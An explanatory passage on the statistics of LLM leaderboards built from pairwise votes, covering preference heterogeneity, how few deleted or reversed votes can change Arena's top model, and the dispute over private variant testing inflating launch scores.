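A Bradley–Terry fit treats this disagreement as noise around one shared ranking. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, instead give each combination of user and task its own strength of preference. They define the best model as the one with the highest utility, or benefit to users, averaged over all users and tasks, which can differ from the model that wins the most votes.

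Suppose users prefer A by 400 Elo points in 60% of cases and prefer B by 800 points in the other 40%. On average, B is ahead by 80 points. But A wins 91% of votes in the first group and 1% in the second, so A gets 55% of the votes overall. Doubling a preference from 400 to 800 points raises the favourite's vote share only from 91% to 99%, so the overall result barely reflects the second group's stronger preference.

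Votes from new users only make the 55% estimate more precise. Recovering the strength of a preference requires asking the same user about the same task several times. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per user and task grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

An obvious method needs many more repeats. It estimates each strength by maximum likelihood, limits it to the allowed range, and averages the results. Since the limit cuts off overestimates of the strongest preferences but not underestimates, the average is biased, and the number of repeats has to grow with 1/gap². One of the better methods scores W wins and L losses as

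H(W) − H(L), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

A model with three wins and one loss scores 1.83 − 1 = 0.83, while the usual log-odds estimate is ln 3, or 1.10. The score stays finite even when one model wins every time, and its average error shrinks exponentially as the number of repeats grows. In the example above, its average favours A until there are 20 repeats per user and task, when it first favours B.

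Another of their methods randomises the number of repeats. Most users answer a few times, a few answer many times, and later answers get extra weight. The average number of repeats then stays constant however small the gap is. Even a few repeats would be a change for Arena, where 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, usually on different tasks.

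A dueling bandit that plays A against B again with new visitors measures A's share of the votes, which is the right quantity for finding a Condorcet or Borda winner. If the developer wants the model with the highest average utility, more of these votes can increase confidence in the wrong model. These two definitions of "best" seldom conflict when preferences are mild, because the win curve is then nearly straight. The theory also assumes independent votes, but someone who sees the same two answers twice will probably vote the same way. New answers to the same task would partly solve this.

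### Removing or reversing a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how few votes need to be deleted to change a leaderboard's top model. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the rating gap between two models, deletes the votes that contribute most, and refits the ratings. The refit confirms every change they report, but the method may miss other small sets of votes whose deletion would also change the top model.

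On Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to change the leader. Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to added and reversed votes and applied it to seven datasets. The table gives the number of votes, or game results in sport, that changed the leader in six of these datasets.

| Record | Size | Deletions needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
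| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 3 |

They needed five deletions on Chatbot Arena where Huang and colleagues needed two, perhaps because the studies treat ties differently.

These small numbers mostly reflect a near-tie at the top. The 64 models in the Chatbot Arena record average about 1,800 votes each. Deleting one vote changes such a model's rating by at most about 0.4 Elo points if its opponents are of similar strength, so five deletions can overturn a lead of about 2 points. The margin of error on each rating is about ±16 points, so the confidence intervals already show that the order of the top two is uncertain.

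Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written prompts. A wider gap between its top two models would also make it more robust, since they found that sensitivity depends on the rating gap. Rankings from human votes and from AI judges were about equally fragile.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the changes needed for a lower-ranked model to overtake its neighbour by more than both margins of error. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as swapping the two models' estimated ratings. Between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 12 reversed votes instead of one.

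Random changes hardly affected the rankings, so the main danger is someone who chooses votes deliberately. Pushing a chosen model into or out of the top group took about 74 votes on average with a newer attack, compared with 92 for an earlier one.

Removing a whole model can cause larger changes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and its 6.2% of the votes from the Chatbot Arena record, 28 other models changed rank. One moved ten places, and five places in the top ten changed. If Bradley–Terry held exactly and votes were plentiful, removing a model would not change the order of the others. Arena retires models regularly, so its rankings depend partly on which ones it keeps.

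### Private variants and uneven sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Arena's procedures gave a few developers an unfair advantage. Developers could test variants privately, publish the best score and withhold the rest, and one provider tested 27 variants this way. According to Cohere, an AI developer that took part in the study, the analysis covers 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

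Cohere's models compete on the same leaderboard. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the study's account of how it began. After submitting the open model Aya Expanse, the researchers noticed that Arena showed it to visitors much less often than proprietary models. They asked Arena about this in November 2024 and learned during the discussions that some providers were privately testing several variants.

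Choosing the best of several variants inflates a rating. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good variants. After n votes against well-matched opponents, each variant's estimated rating has a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The highest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the top-rated variant appears about 21 points stronger than it is.

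| Identical variants tested | Inflation with 200 votes each | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 38 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 | 46 | 21 | 12 |
| 50 | 55 | 25 | 14 |

In the study's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. If all the variants were equally good and each got about 170 votes, chance alone would produce a gain that large. In practice variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best is real. If the true ratings of 20 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes, the best score is about 43 points above the average. About 33 of those points are real improvement and 10 are luck.

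In its reply, Arena says that an original plot, which suggested gains of over 100 points, used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to its data. Arena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. It adds that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

Arena also says the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant's published rating combines 1,000 test votes with later ones, 2,000 new votes cut the inflation to a third, from 21 points to 7. Arena planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Testing ten identical variants with 1,000 votes each would not trigger that label but would still inflate the launch score by 17 points, more than enough to reorder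 leaders 5 points apart.

In one disputed example, two submissions of the same model scored 1069 and 1054. Arena points out that their confidence intervals overlap, so the 15-point difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher score can exploit that noise.

Arena also rejects the charge of favouritism. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and it helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in early 2025. It gives leading models extra weight regardless of who made them, and large laboratories often have several. Arena also disputes the study's finding that open models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard. It puts the share at 40.9% because it counts open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

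The study also reported that training on Arena's data could improve performance by 112%. Arena replies that this result comes from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, not from votes on the site.

Any search that picks the best entrant, including one run by a dueling bandit, inflates the winner's estimated rating. A developer choosing between private variants can still use the search to pick one, but should estimate its rating only from votes collected afterward.
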